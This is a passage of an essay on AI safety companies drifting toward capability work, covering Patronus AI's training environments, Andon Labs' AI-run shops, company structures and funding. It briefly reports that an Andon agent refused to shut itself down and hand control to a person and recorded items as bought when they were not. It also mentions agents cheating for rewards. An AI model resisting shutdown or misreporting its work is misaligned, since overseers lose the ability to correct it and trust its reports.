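Hobbhahn's main worry about safety companies is "getting pulled sideways". For example, a company that sells safety evaluations to labs may learn that the labs also want capability tests and environments for training agents, and find that these are more profitable. A training environment is a simulated workplace where an agent attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

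Patronus AI has moved in this direction. Its founders had worked on responsible AI at Meta, and Patronus became known for testing language models. VentureBeat's *AI agents fail 63% of the time on complex tasks* still called it an "evaluation startup" when it launched a system that generates training environments. Patronus AI's *Introducing Generative Simulators* gives the aim as "to advance AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and reports that revenue had grown fifteenfold that year. Patronus also writes that labs now use FinanceBench, its test of financial questions, as a training environment.

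In *Simulating the Digital World*, Inbar and Levine (2026) explain why their investment firm led a $50 million round in Patronus. Most of the leading labs are Patronus customers, and Inbar and Levine expect training environments to become basic infrastructure for AI. They hardly mention safety beyond the need to stop agents from cheating for rewards. Patronus's work has some safety value because better environments can make agents more reliable, but customers are mainly paying for more capable agents.

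Andon Labs is harder to classify. It began by selling evaluations, then put an AI agent in charge of a vending machine in Anthropic's office. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon's agents now run a shop in San Francisco, where they hired two people, and a café in Sweden. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* says the company builds "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and uses them to study how to control AI.

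Real shops reveal failures that a staged test might miss. When about 25 journalists used an Andon agent to order supplies, it refused requests for firearms and a forged letter of approval, but recorded some items as bought when they were not. It also refused to shut itself down and hand control to a person. Petersson now advises large companies to let an AI run a copy of their business to see how close they are to "being completely replaced". If they follow this advice, Andon's work will both expose the faults of autonomous AI and speed up its use.

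Companies can also move into safety from other work. Alice spent years protecting online platforms before it tested AI models, and Arena ranked models by popularity before it added a ranking for unwanted behaviour. Coordinal's founder was moving towards a non-profit structure but wondered whether a for-profit company could bring more money into the field.

Mawby and Landes accept that many safety startups will drift, but call this "often a feature rather than a bug" when the original plan was poor. Researchers with secure grants can spend years on the wrong problem, while a company without customers learns its mistake quickly. This is a good argument for products that protect their buyers, but it fails for the $100,000 measure described earlier. No one would buy that measure even though it is worth $1 million a year to society, so a founder who judged it by sales would abandon it.

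In the comments on the essay, a reader complains that safety companies "almost inevitably devolve into making things worse". According to the reply, Anthropic is the strongest example, since it was founded for safety and now helps advance the AI frontier, but it has also used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Also according to the reply, there are too few examples to establish a pattern, which is fair even when Patronus is counted as one more.

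Petersson describes a founder's impact as magnitude times direction, and thinks people in AI safety worry too much about direction. If pure research scores 5 × 1 and a large company with a diluted purpose scores 100 × 0.1, the company does twice as much good. But if the company's direction drifts to −0.1, it does twice as much harm as the research does good. A founder whose company is growing fast may not notice the change. Hobbhahn admits to worrying about this personally, because there is nearly always an argument that a profitable detour will eventually help safety.

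Some founders try to prevent drift through their company's structure. Apart advises them to take investment late and keep control of the company. Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for an independent director, who may put the company's mission before other considerations, and will reserve a second if the board grows to six. Independent directors will be a minority, so their influence depends on powers that Apollo's announcement does not describe. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) lists stronger protections that OpenAI once had: a non-profit parent with full control, caps on investors' returns and a duty to put safety before profit. OpenAI announced plans to change this structure in late 2024. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that by the time the company had restructured, it had removed "safely" from its mission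 statement.

### Helping labs go faster

A company that stays focused on safety could still speed up AI. Another reader of Mawby and Landes's essay fears that labs will respond to each new alignment technique by racing harder and keeping the same level of risk. For example, if a monitor halves the chance that an agent causes an accident, and a lab then releases twice as many agents, the expected number of accidents stays the same. The reader thinks AI's present faults are useful because they slow it down.

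Others in that discussion reply that money and national security drive the race, and that labs would hardly slow down without alignment research. Supporters of safety startups add that far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe, so a small company does little to speed up the race, and its staff might otherwise have joined a lab. This is convincing for a twenty-person company that sells audits, but less so for Patronus, since most leading labs use its products.

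The critics disagree about which companies do harm. In the discussion of Coordinal's question, one commenter first wrote that every for-profit started by safety-conscious people had been "net negative", then narrowed the claim to general frontier labs. Another counted Goodfire and Gray Swan as beneficial. The objection is therefore strongest against companies that train frontier models or supply the training, and most companies that sell assurance do neither.

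### Risks that profit will not reduce

Ralston accepts that some dangers are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions", and names existential threats from misaligned AI, surveillance that entrenches authoritarian governments, and the breakdown of any shared sense of reality. Most victims of these harms are not customers, and addressing them requires public investment, international cooperation and sustained research.

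Jones's model suggests that governments could justify spending a lot to reduce the risk from AI. In most of its scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. For the United States that would be roughly $300 billion a year, about a hundred times what Gartner expects the whole world to spend on securing AI in 2026. The result depends on the spending being effective, and no one knows how to spend that much on AI safety effectively.

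A small number of donors now pay for much of this work. The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months, then disappeared when the FTX cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022. Hobbhahn suggests paying researchers for six months to find out whether their work could become a product. The money would become an investment in a new company if it could, and a donation to a new non-profit if it couldn't.
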